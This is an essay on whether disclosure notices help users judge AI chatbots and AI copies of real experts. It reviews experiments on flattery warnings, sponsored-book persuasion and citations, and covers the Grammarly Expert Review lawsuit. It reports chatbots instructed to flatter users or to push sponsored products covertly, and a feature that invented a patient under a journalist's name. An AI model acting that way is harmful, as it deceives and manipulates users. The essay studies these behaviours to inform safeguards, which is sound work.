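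In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested whether a warning could prevent this. They analyzed the responses of 2,610 people who had been in certain kinds of dispute, such as over excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant discussed their own dispute with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified.

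The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of three banners above the chat, or no banner. One only labeled the chatbot as AI. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also included a warning that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Afterward, participants rated the chatbot, said whether they had been in the right, and answered questions about repairing the conflict, for example by apologizing.

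The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. Both warnings about flattery made the chatbot seem slightly less ethical, competent and objective, and made people slightly less inclined to use it again (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). The warnings didn't make participants feel less understood or cared for, and they didn't reliably change how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

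The evidence is mixed for the gap Ibrahim and colleagues see between how people perceive an AI and how much it influences them. The strongest warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations and participants' belief that they were right by 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two were almost the same size. The 95% range for the second runs from a reduction of 0.20 to an increase of 0.02, so the warning may have made people slightly less sure of themselves.

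The result is clearer for willingness to repair the conflict, which the strongest warning changed by −0.01 standard deviations. The upper end of the range is an improvement of only 0.09, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. The warning may have made some people less certain, but it almost certainly didn't make many of them more willing to apologize.

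Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of its influence the warnings removed. If flattery raised people's belief that they were right by 0.3 standard deviations, a warning that removed half of this would have an effect of 0.15, which the results can't rule out. If flattery raised it by 0.6, a warning that also removed half would have an effect of 0.3, which the results do rule out. So the difference between this experiment and the one on policies may be smaller than it looks.

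### Why did one notice do more than the other?

One likely reason is that the purpose disclosure was more definite. It told participants that the chatbot was trying to change their minds and in which direction. The flattery banner said only that the chatbot "may" agree with them when they were wrong, although the chatbot had instructions to side with every user. Participants could accept that a chatbot flatters people in general and still assume that it wasn't flattering them.

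Another experiment supports the idea that direction matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT argued for the view most academic economists hold. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

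Among participants who first read that ChatGPT's training data were skewed against their political party, agreement with the misconception fell by only 0.93 points. Others also read about political donations or statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that suggested he favored the other side, and saw a photograph of him with one of that side's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less than without a warning. A general warning that AI systems can be biased weakened persuasion significantly less than either of these. A warning that names the direction of the bias is more useful because people then know which arguments to doubt.

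People may also resist a system less when they like what it tells them. Someone who opposes a policy has a reason to argue with a chatbot that supports it, but few people want to argue with one that says they behaved well. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people even when they knew it was insincere. The policy experiment is only a weak check on this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the purpose disclosure's effect on anger or counterarguing depended on people's initial support for the policy, but they didn't report the same test for persuasion. Agreeing with a policy is also less personal than wanting to be right about a quarrel with a sister.

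People may also find it harder to resist influence that feels like their own thinking. In a study of biased autocomplete, people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences, and their opinions moved toward the views in its suggestions. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," the researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American, but "nothing helped." A flattering chatbot's influence is similar, because it mostly repeats and strengthens the user's own account of events.

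Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that warnings might make people rely on a system more by giving them a false sense that they understand it. This is less convincing as a general explanation, because the purpose disclosure in the policy experiment told people much more about how the chatbot worked, and they followed the chatbot less.

Finally, correcting for flattery requires different knowledge from resisting an argument for a policy. A person can try to resist the argument by thinking of arguments against it, but to correct for flattery they have to work out what a fair listener would have said, which may depend on facts only the other party to the quarrel knows. Even someone who takes the warning seriously may therefore not know how far to adjust.

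An experiment could test whether the notice's wording or its subject matters by giving the flattering chatbot the same kind of notice as the policy chatbot. The notice would state that the chatbot has instructions to take the user's side, whatever the user did, and would quote those instructions. If people then became less sure they were right, the original banner was probably too vague; if they didn't, flattery itself is probably harder to resist. Adding a coach's name to half of the chatbots would show whether a warning works less well when the praise seems to come from someone the user admires.

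### When a copy recommends the expert's own product

Users might need to know about a person's financial interests as well as the fact that they're talking to an AI. For example, Mark Hyman's AI copy suggested a testing company he co-founded. The suggestion may have been good, but an AI label wouldn't have disclosed Hyman's stake, and users who didn't know about it couldn't take it into account.

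What a notice says about payment can change how people react. In *Effects of different sponsorship disclosure message types* (2020), people had less trust in a reviewer who disclosed a payment or a sales commission. Disclosing a commission also worsened their opinion of the brand. A review that disclosed a free product was as acceptable to them as one with no disclosure. An expert who owns part of a company may gain far more from a recommendation than a reviewer on commission would. A notice that says "Dr. Hyman co-founded this company" is therefore more useful to a user than one that says "this answer may contain promotional content."

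A platform that sells no products itself can still have this problem. Dyson writes that Onix and its AIs don't sell drugs, supplements or devices, which removes one incentive for Onix to push products. But an expert could sell a supplement elsewhere and mention it in the articles and talks that go into the copy's archive. If a user asked about sleep, the search software could retrieve one of those passages, and the underlying model could turn it into a recommendation.

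The notice in the policy experiment quoted the chatbot's instructions, but the copy in this example could promote a supplement without being instructed to. The notice "This AI has no sales instructions" would then be accurate but misleading. A useful notice would also have to cover the expert's financial interests and the material in the archive.

#### A bookshop with hidden promotions

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the closest test of a selling chatbot in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. They randomly marked one in five of the books as sponsored. In some versions, the sponsored books just appeared first. In others, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose them.

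One version of the persuasive chatbot came with a warning that it would promote certain books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label. Another version was instructed to promote them without letting the reader notice. Afterward, participants said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favored. The last column of the table shows their average accuracy, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

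| How the shop promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming favored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that persuaded covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 34.4 points higher when the chatbot tried to persuade them than when it only listed such books first. The warning and labels reduced this effect by 5.7 points, or about a sixth, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. The standard errors imply a 95% range from a reduction of about 12.5 points to an increase of about 1. At best, the notice removed a little over a third of the effect, less than the half that the purpose disclosure removed in the policy experiment.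 The researchers recruited the two groups a few weeks apart, so the comparison is slightly less reliable.

This result shows that a definite warning isn't always enough. People may have had less reason to resist because they wanted a book anyway, and a sponsored one could suit them as well as any other. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books weren't worse on average. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as everyone else.

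But the persuasive chatbots also made it harder to compare books by describing sponsored books warmly and at length while giving the others flat descriptions with caveats. Playing down the alternatives was more closely linked to people's choices than praising the sponsored books. Even if a label prompts readers to discount the praise, they still won't know the good points the chatbot left out about the other books. Similarly, an AI copy of a doctor could favor the doctor's own blood test mainly by dwelling on what cheaper tests miss.

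The low accuracy score in the labeled version is harder to interpret. Perhaps many participants saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, as Salvi and colleagues suggest. But others may have noticed the promotion and not called it bias because the shop had disclosed it. The debriefing still told participants something new. After the researchers explained the experiment and let them reconsider, the share who kept their book fell by 5 points in the labeled version, about the same as in the versions without labels.

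The models sometimes presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of a book's quality or relevance. An AI copy of an expert could do this more convincingly. For example, "I helped start this company because the existing tests weren't good enough" discloses a financial interest but also gives a reason to buy, which may even be a good one if the expert really said it. Such a disclosure could increase a user's confidence in the product. A separate notice in neutral language would be less likely to have that effect.

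These notices all depend on someone being honest. *Revealed*, an investigation by the British fact-checking organization Full Fact, describes deepfakes of real academics that promoted supplements on TikTok and Instagram. In one, a fake professor recommended a probiotic for women in menopause. Some viewers appeared to believe it, and one commented that the products sounded worth trying but were expensive. TikTok already required users to label AI-generated content. A seller who deepfakes a professor is unlikely to disclose who gets the money, so only the platform or the professor could warn viewers.

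### Does more resistance mean better judgment?

A notice that makes people resist a chatbot can leave them worse informed. In the policy experiment, an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate. Accurate facts can still be one-sided, so participants had good reason to be cautious, but the purpose disclosure mostly weakened the effect of true information. Most of the policies have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosure improved anyone's opinions about them.

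The harm is easier to see in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where ChatGPT defended the consensus among economists. Among people who strongly believed a misconception, 34.4% of those who got no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who got the strongest warning. The warning made them argue more with advice that experts would consider correct.

Warnings can help people reject wrong advice that they can check. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had students act as clinicians and sort tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. The AI that helped them made systematic mistakes. Students who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean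 the same thing. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistakes once they were working alone.

The students could check the answer by looking at the cells themselves, but someone who asks an AI copy of a dietitian about electrolytes usually can't check so easily. In a third experiment, people who had a visible clue and a warning still made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked without it.

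A notice about a financial interest has one advantage over a notice that covers a whole conversation, because it can appear on only some answers. Suppose an AI copy of a sleep doctor disagrees with its users on 100 two-option questions. It is right on 50 of the 70 ordinary questions, but on only 10 of the 30 about the doctor's own supplement. Users who follow the copy 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, make 52 correct decisions.

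If a notice at the start halves how often users follow the AI on every question, they make 46. They avoid some bad supplement advice but lose more good advice about everything else. If the notice appears only on answers about the supplement, and halves how often users follow those, they make 55. They still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one within either group, but they rely less on the supplement answers, which are wrong more often.

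The notice helps only if the doctor's financial interest is a sign of worse advice. If the copy were right on 20 of the 30 supplement questions, the same notice would lead users to make 3 fewer correct decisions instead of 3 more. Users might also trust answers without a notice too much, since a doctor with nothing to sell can still be wrong about sleep.

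## Can showing what the person actually said help users judge each answer?

A notice beside a sleep doctor's supplement advice can make users more careful about those answers, but it doesn't help them judge the others. To judge those, they need evidence about each answer, such as whether the doctor ever said it. Experiments on unnamed AI systems suggest that this kind of evidence can help, mainly when people read it, but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. None of these experiments used an AI copy of a real person.

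### How to tell whether a notice works

A test of calibrated reliance has to count how often users follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{share of right advice followed} - \text{share of wrong advice followed}$$

The gap between how often someone follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice is zero if they follow all of it or none of it. Suppose that, without a notice, users of a copy follow 80% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice, a gap of 20 points. A general warning that AI makes mistakes lowers the rates to 65% and 45%. Users are more cautious, but the gap is still 20 points, so they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Useful evidence beside each answer changes the rates to 78% and 35%, and the gap grows to 43 points.

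These rates are invented, but they show why less reliance doesn't always mean better decisions. Suppose the user and the copy disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the copy is right on half of them. Users make 60 correct decisions without a notice, 60 with the general warning and about 72 with the evidence. If the copy is right on 80 of the questions, the numbers are 72, 63 and 75, so the warning leads users to make nine fewer correct decisions than they would without a notice.

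### Separating the person's words from the model's guesses

Andersson and Elmqvist think users need more than a label saying that a copy is involved. They propose that the interface mark whether each statement relays something the person wrote or is an inference about what they might think. It could also link relayed statements to their source, signal when a question goes beyond the archive, and offer an easy way to ask the real person. They have not tested these proposals on users.

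If a Circle employee asked the Allaire bot about opening an office in Brazil, the bot could quote and link to a memo in which Allaire worried about hiring costs, and label its advice to wait as an inference. The employee would learn that Allaire cares about hiring costs but has taken no position on Brazil.

Marking inferences could improve calibration even for users who can't judge the advice itself. In the earlier example of a coach's copy, 60 of every 100 answers reproduced the coach's judgment and were right 90% of the time, while the other 40 came from the model and were right 70% of the time. If the interface separated the two groups perfectly, a user who followed only the coach's answers would follow 54 of the 82 right answers (66%) and 6 of the 18 wrong ones (33%), a gap of 33 points.

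The same marking would do harm if the coach were less reliable than the model. If the coach were right 60% of the time and the model 85%, the same user would follow 51% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

Quotation marks are probably the clearest way to show that a statement is the person's own. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had crowd workers check whether cited passages supported the sentences in AI answers. They were fastest when the answer quoted the passages word for word. Paraphrases took over 40% longer to check, and the freest answers took up to three times as long. But people found the freer answers more useful. One answer about how often to test blood sugar consisted of nine quotations, which made it easy to verify but tedious to read. As a compromise, an AI presented as a known person could quote one or two of that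 person's sentences and mark the rest as the model's.

Even an accurate quotation can lead users to trust the inference that follows it too much. In the study of everyday dilemmas by Park and colleagues, people most often chose an adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the option those values counted against. If an AI copy of a coach correctly quotes the coach as saying that family comes first, then infers that a subscriber should turn down a promotion, the subscriber may accept the conclusion because they like the principle, even though the coach might have recommended accepting the promotion.

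### Do people use sources when they have them?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on source links. The researchers gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

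| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Changes in the gap are therefore more informative than its level. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, improving the gap by 16 points.

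Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a source. When people did click, they agreed with 82% of Theta's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, a gap of 19 points. When they had sources but didn't click, they agreed with right and wrong answers about equally often, a gap of about −1 point. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. But the difference suggests that a copy should show the relevant sentence beside the answer instead of making users open a link.

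People may also overestimate how often they check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey of 1,000 US users of AI, about 95% of whom said they verified chatbots' answers at least some of the time. The two results are compatible, because someone can check an answer about medicine but not one about Brazil. Still, a company shouldn't assume that users will read a source just because they say they want one.

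Whether showing the person's words helps users judge an answer probably depends largely on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A subscriber to an AI copy of a doctor can compare its statement with one quoted sentence in seconds, but reading the doctor's whole article might take longer than asking someone else.

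Contradictions can also help users catch mistakes. Theta wrongly said that Brazil has two-thirds of South America's population, but its own figures, 213 million and 430 million, put the share at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may have been easier. A quotation could expose a similar contradiction between a copy's answer and what the person said. If a copy of a doctor recommends a nightly supplement and the doctor's own sentence beside it advises against nightly use, the user has a good reason to doubt the recommendation.

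### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues' sources were real and mostly accurate, but commercial systems can do worse. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tested ten models that cite web pages and estimated that up to 90% of users would encounter at least one structurally misleading citation. Readers don't necessarily penalize bad citations. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as large an increase in preference as citations that supported the claim.

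Doctors who read the cited passages can still make mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin conditions. The doctors then saw an AI system's answer with passages from medical texts, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The table covers the decisions where only the doctor or only the system was right at first.

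| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the system's right answer | Gave up their own right answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 76.9% | 65.2% | 11.7 |
| None supported the answer | 34.0% | 8.0% | 26.0 |
| All of these decisions | 64.3% | 35.4% | 28.9 |

Physicians were much more likely to accept the system's answer, right or wrong, when they thought a citation supported it. The gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers was therefore smaller among answers they judged supported than among those they judged unsupported. But the overall gap was larger than either, because physicians found support for 71% of the right answers and only 48% of the wrong ones. Judging the citations helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but it made them too confident in the wrong answers they thought were supported.

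The figure of 65.2% comes from only 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random, and every physician saw them, so we can't tell from the study how the physicians would have done without them. The result is still a reason for concern about AI copies, because their users usually know less than a dermatologist. Chanda and colleagues also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that their reputation wouldn't influence the ratings. An AI copy can't hide its source, because its quotations are meant to show what a known person wrote.

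Marking unsupported claims may lower people's stated trust in a system without changing how much they rely on it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that matched a chatbot's claims to evidence in scientific papers, showing which claims had no support and which of the papers' claims the chatbot had left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers used this interface and an ordinary one with citations to edit AI-written drafts about missions to Mars. They trusted the model less with the detailed interface (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22) but kept about as much of the drafts (averages of 0.75 and 0.73, on a scale where 1 means no edits).

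The researchers may still have noticed the problems. The scale counts changed words, so someone who corrected one crucial number would seem to have relied on the draft almost completely. Participants also found the detailed interface harder to use, and the researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each task. A subscriber who asks a copy one question has less to read and might act on the markings more often.

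### What should a copy do when the archive runs out?

The simplest signal would be for the copy to tell users when the person never addressed a question, but a model's account of what it draws on is unreliable. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had models play a user who had never heard of certain real items. In 96 questions to each of two models, the simulated user never claimed to know an item, but its ratings showed that the model was still using information about the items. A copy could similarly claim to use only the doctor's articles while the underlying model fills in the rest.

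The search software could provide a better signal, because it records which passages it found. But a passage can be similar to a question without answering it. An article on electrolytes for runners will match a question about electrolytes and kidney disease, although its advice could be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. The software therefore has to check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question, as well as whether they are similar to it.

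The dermatology system made such a check, using a model to assess whether the passages from each search contained enough to answer the question. If they didn't, the system searched again, for up to three searches in total. Only 45.5% of 4,855 exam questions passed the check. Chanda and colleagues drew the physicians' questions from those that passed, and the physicians still found no supporting passage for about one in five. A similar check on a coach's archive would probably rule out many questions and still let through some it shouldn't.

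Telling users about the uncertainty is a separate problem. In the main experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the starting dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and the wrong dose was five times the right one. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious sentence.

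High confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5. Right answers were also rated 0.15 points higher than wrong ones. The researchers had paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers equally often, so confidence gave no clue to whether an answer was right. If right answers had always come with high confidence and wrong answers with low, the two effects would have added up to about 0.3 points, which is still small. The experiment measured ratings, not whether anyone would have taken the drug.

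People also disagreed about what confidence meant. In interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of it that was accurate or that matched the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked. With an AI copy of a doctor, "85% confident" could mean either that the advice is probably right or that the doctor would probably give it. If the copy says "I'm not sure" in the doctor's cloned voice, a listener may think the doctor has considered the question and found it difficult.

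### Asking users to decide first

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for prompts such as asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published an influential test of these prompts in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the prompts reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

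Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing prompt failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The prompts were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that prompts can make people more inclined to accept a machine's advice, and that physicians can tire of alerts and stop paying attention.

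The physicians in the dermatology study all recorded their own answers before seeing the system's, but they still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. People who decide first can compare the advice with their own answer, but they still have to work out which is better.

For AI copies, the prompt should depend on what the user wants to know. An employee could write down how they expect Allaire to react before asking the Allaire bot. If the answer surprised them, they would have reason to look at the source or ask Allaire. A parent who consults a copy of Zhang Xuefeng because they know nothing about universities has no useful first answer to give. The questions about budget and risks in the Xiaohongshu guide would suit them better.

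### What careful professionals missed

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether people with relevant experience could find flaws when actively looking for them. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-generated analyses of a hypothetical television company's sales. A highlighted note with each analysis warned that the AI often made mistakes, some hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and then list its shortcomings. The three who did best would earn a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

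No flaw was obvious to everyone, and some that could have led to bad decisions went unnoticed by all ten marketing professionals. Spotting many of the flaws required no technical knowledge. For example, most of the professionals didn't object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. They were better at spotting errors in what the AI had written than at noticing what it had left out.

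Clearer presentation helped people notice one simple mistake. The AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, the researchers divided the analysis into separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed. When the researchers also listed alternative methods at each step, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the extra material was too technical. On some other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found more flaws.

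In these surveys, a warning, a bonus and relevant experience together weren't enough. The samples were tiny and every participant got the warning, so the results don't show that warnings are useless. Virk and Liu also tested a harder task than checking a quotation, but users of copies face the same difficulty with omissions. A copy might accurately quote a doctor's 2015 article recommending a treatment and leave out a 2023 talk in which the doctor advised against it. Because the quotation and the link would both be genuine, the user would have no reason to look further. The software should therefore search for later statements and disagreements as well as for support, and show the date of everything it quotes.

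### Rewriting a doctor's notice

Suppose an AI copy of a fictional sleep doctor, Dr. Reyes, has this notice: "Powered by Dr. Reyes's expertise. AI-generated responses may be inaccurate." The first sentence encourages users to believe that she stands behind the answers and would give the same ones, even though the second implies that she isn't answering. The general caution about accuracy is unlikely to help much. Shi and DiFranzo cite three experiments on AI-generated science texts in which different disclaimers had no consistent effect on credibility.

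A user asks the copy how to sleep after night shifts. A better notice would address each belief separately and appear beside the answer:

| Belief | New wording |
|---|---|
| Presence: Dr. Reyes is answering now | "This is software. Dr. Reyes is not in this conversation." |
| Approval: she has checked the answer | "No doctor has checked this answer. Dr. Reyes chose the articles that the software searches." |
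| Fidelity: she would say the same | "The words in quotation marks are from her article of March 2024. The advice about night shifts is the software's guess. We found nothing by her on that subject." |

A button below it would let the user send the question to her clinic and show how long a reply usually takes. The extra work might be manageable. If a copy had 100 conversations a day, as Lennybot does, and users forwarded one question for every 50 conversations, the clinic would have two questions a day to answer. It could add the replies to the archive, so that later users would get the doctor's view instead of a guess.

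When a living person has reviewed advice from an AI copy of a dead expert, Shi and DiFranzo suggest showing the reviewer's name beside it, along with the admissions year it applies to and any unresolved questions. Requests for help would go to the reviewer, and a change to the model or the records would require a new review. The makers of a free copy may not be able to pay for this.

The presence line is the best tested, and results from unnamed chatbots suggest that it will change little for users who already know they are talking to software. The approval line has not been tested on copies, and its wording could matter. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted material labeled "Human+AI" more than material labeled "AI," but "AI+Human" made no significant difference. Mentioning that Dr. Reyes chose the articles might therefore raise trust in an answer she has never seen, so the new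 wording begins with the fact that no doctor has checked the answer.

The fidelity line has partial support, because source links helped people judge Theta's answers better. It is unknown whether putting a real quotation next to a marked guess helps, especially when both appear under a name the user admires. There is also no evidence on how users would react to "We found nothing by her on that subject." They might ignore the advice, or the honesty might impress them and make them trust the advice more. The button is also untested, and users might take it as a sign that the clinic is monitoring the conversation.

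Even if every line of the notice worked, users would know only where the advice came from. Dr. Reyes's own statements about sleep could still be wrong. A link to a current medical guideline would let users check the advice separately, but it would also lengthen a notice that many of them won't finish reading.

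## What do laws and current products tell users?

Most AI disclosure laws would require only the first line of Dr. Reyes's rewritten notice, which says that she isn't in the conversation. Laws in the EU, California, New York and China require companies to disclose, at least sometimes, that AI is involved. Other laws protect the named person by requiring consent, and American advertising rules cover payment. None of the main laws or rules requires a company to say whether the named person has checked an answer or would agree with it. Grammarly's Expert Review shows how a product can state that a person hasn't endorsed it and still benefit from using their name.

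### Grammarly's unwitting editors

Superhuman, the company that owns the writing assistant Grammarly, launched Expert Review for paying customers in August 2025. The feature commented on drafts under the names of writers and academics, including Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and the journalist Kara Swisher. Some were dead, such as Carl Sagan and, according to eWeek's *Grammarly's AI Expert Review Sparks Backlash Over Consent*, the historian David Abulafia, who died in January 2026. The company apparently asked none of the people it named for permission.

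The investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from a news report that she was one of the experts, and sued. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what customers saw. The software first showed a message that it was finding experts to review the piece, then displayed "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and a short biography. It placed comments such as "Sharpen the opening" under her name beside particular passages. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her and a button that inserted sample text into the draft.

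Casey Newton (2026), in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it*, tested the feature on a colleague's article about a protest at OpenAI. Under the name John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, it suggested opening with sensory details such as chalk dust in the air, which is reasonable advice that any writing manual might give. Under Swisher's name it suggested a digression, which Newton, who knows her, thought was nothing like her real advice. The software chose names to suit the draft, so customers couldn't pick a reviewer. Someone who had never thought of consulting Carreyrou could therefore receive a comment that carried his authority.

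Grammarly stated, a few hundred words into a support page, that its references to experts "do not indicate any affiliation with Grammarly or endorsement by those individuals." This contradicts the belief that the experts gave their approval, but only for users who find it. It doesn't address the belief that the comments faithfully reflect what the experts would say, which the phrase "inspired by" encourages. Users could even believe the experts were present, because the comments appeared in bubbles like those that colleagues leave in a shared document, as Angwin (2026) points out in *Why I'm suing Grammarly*.

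Readers of Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* disagreed about how misleading Grammarly's phrase "inspired by" was. One argued that it conventionally signals that someone hasn't authorized a work, as in films "inspired by a true story." Another replied that Grammarly had attached specific advice to specific people. The phrase makes customers less likely to think Angwin wrote the comment, but her name beside it still suggests that she would say something similar.

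One suggestion under Angwin's name was to replace the first sentence of a draft news article with a story about a patient called Laura, whom the software had invented. The article was about hospital websites that sent patients' information to Facebook. No investigative journalist could recommend inventing a patient, but a student who didn't know better might have accepted the suggestion because it seemed to come from an experienced reporter.

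After the first complaints, Superhuman said experts could opt out by email. Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) noted that this didn't help writers who were dead or hadn't heard about the feature. Superhuman disabled it on March 11, 2026, the day Angwin filed her suit. In a statement to Times Higher Education (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, 2026), chief executive Shishir Mehrotra apologized and said few people had used the feature, but called the legal claims "without merit."

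The case is a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, at least hundreds of people by the complaint's estimate. It alleges violations of New York and California law and raises the question of whether Superhuman unjustly enriched itself. Judge John G. Koeltl is hearing it in federal court in New York. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) reported the filing but no ruling.

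The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers* also quotes Mehrotra defending the idea behind the feature on the grounds that people should get attribution if a product uses their work. But attribution normally helps a reader find what someone wrote, whereas Expert Review put people's names on advice they hadn't given. The software did mention Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* as the inspiration for its suggestion. That could help a customer learn about his style, but it doesn't show that he would have edited this article the same way.

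Newton concedes that ordinary chatbots do something similar when a user asks them to edit a draft as Casey Newton would, also without permission or payment. He still thinks Grammarly's version was worse, because the company chose the names and sold the result. Expert Review customers also received a name they hadn't requested when they asked for feedback, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an imitation knows they asked for it.

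### Why the named person's consent isn't enough

Angwin's suit is about her right to control the use of her name. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that the right of publicity concerns whether a company used someone's identity, while copyright concerns whether it copied their creative work. Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which dates from 1909, makes it a misdemeanor to use a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. A California law from 1971 also requires consent before a company uses someone's name or likeness to sell things.

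These rights depend on where a person lives. In an essay quoted by FlowingData (2026), Angwin explains that some states' laws cover only advertising, others cover all commercial uses, and some protect only celebrities. She wants a federal right. Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* also supports one, and asks Congress to add authors' names to the No Fakes Act, a bill against unauthorized digital replicas. The bill targets realistic imitations of a voice or face, which Expert Review did not use. Authors Alliance's *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law is Enough?* (2026) urges more caution, because Angwin very probably has a good case under existing law.

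Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the AI company Lovo for selling clones of their voices. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), the court dismissed their federal trademark claims but let their publicity and contract claims proceed, along with claims under New York's laws against deceptive business practices and false advertising. Those laws are meant to protect consumers, although the voice actors brought the claims. This was an early ruling, and a court might treat a famous name differently.

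Even if Angwin wins, the law she is using won't necessarily protect Grammarly's customers. If she had signed a contract for a fee, she probably would have had no publicity claim. But if the software had then produced the same story about Laura, the advice would have been just as bad, and customers might have trusted it more because they would have correctly believed that she had approved the product.

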